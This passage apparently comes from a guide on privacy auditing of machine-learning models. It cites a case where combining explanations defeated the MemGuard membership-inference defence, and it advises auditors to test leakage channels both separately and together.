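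Oksuz and colleagues give a similar example from membership inference. A defence called MemGuard adds noise to a classifier's confidence scores to mislead attackers, but attacks that also used explanations still reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89.

The tester should therefore attack each channel alone and then all of them together. If the combined attack scores clearly higher, the separate tests understated the leakage. The combined test has to include whatever the auditor can get without the agreement, such as the public API, older checkpoints and any open-weight model from the same family.
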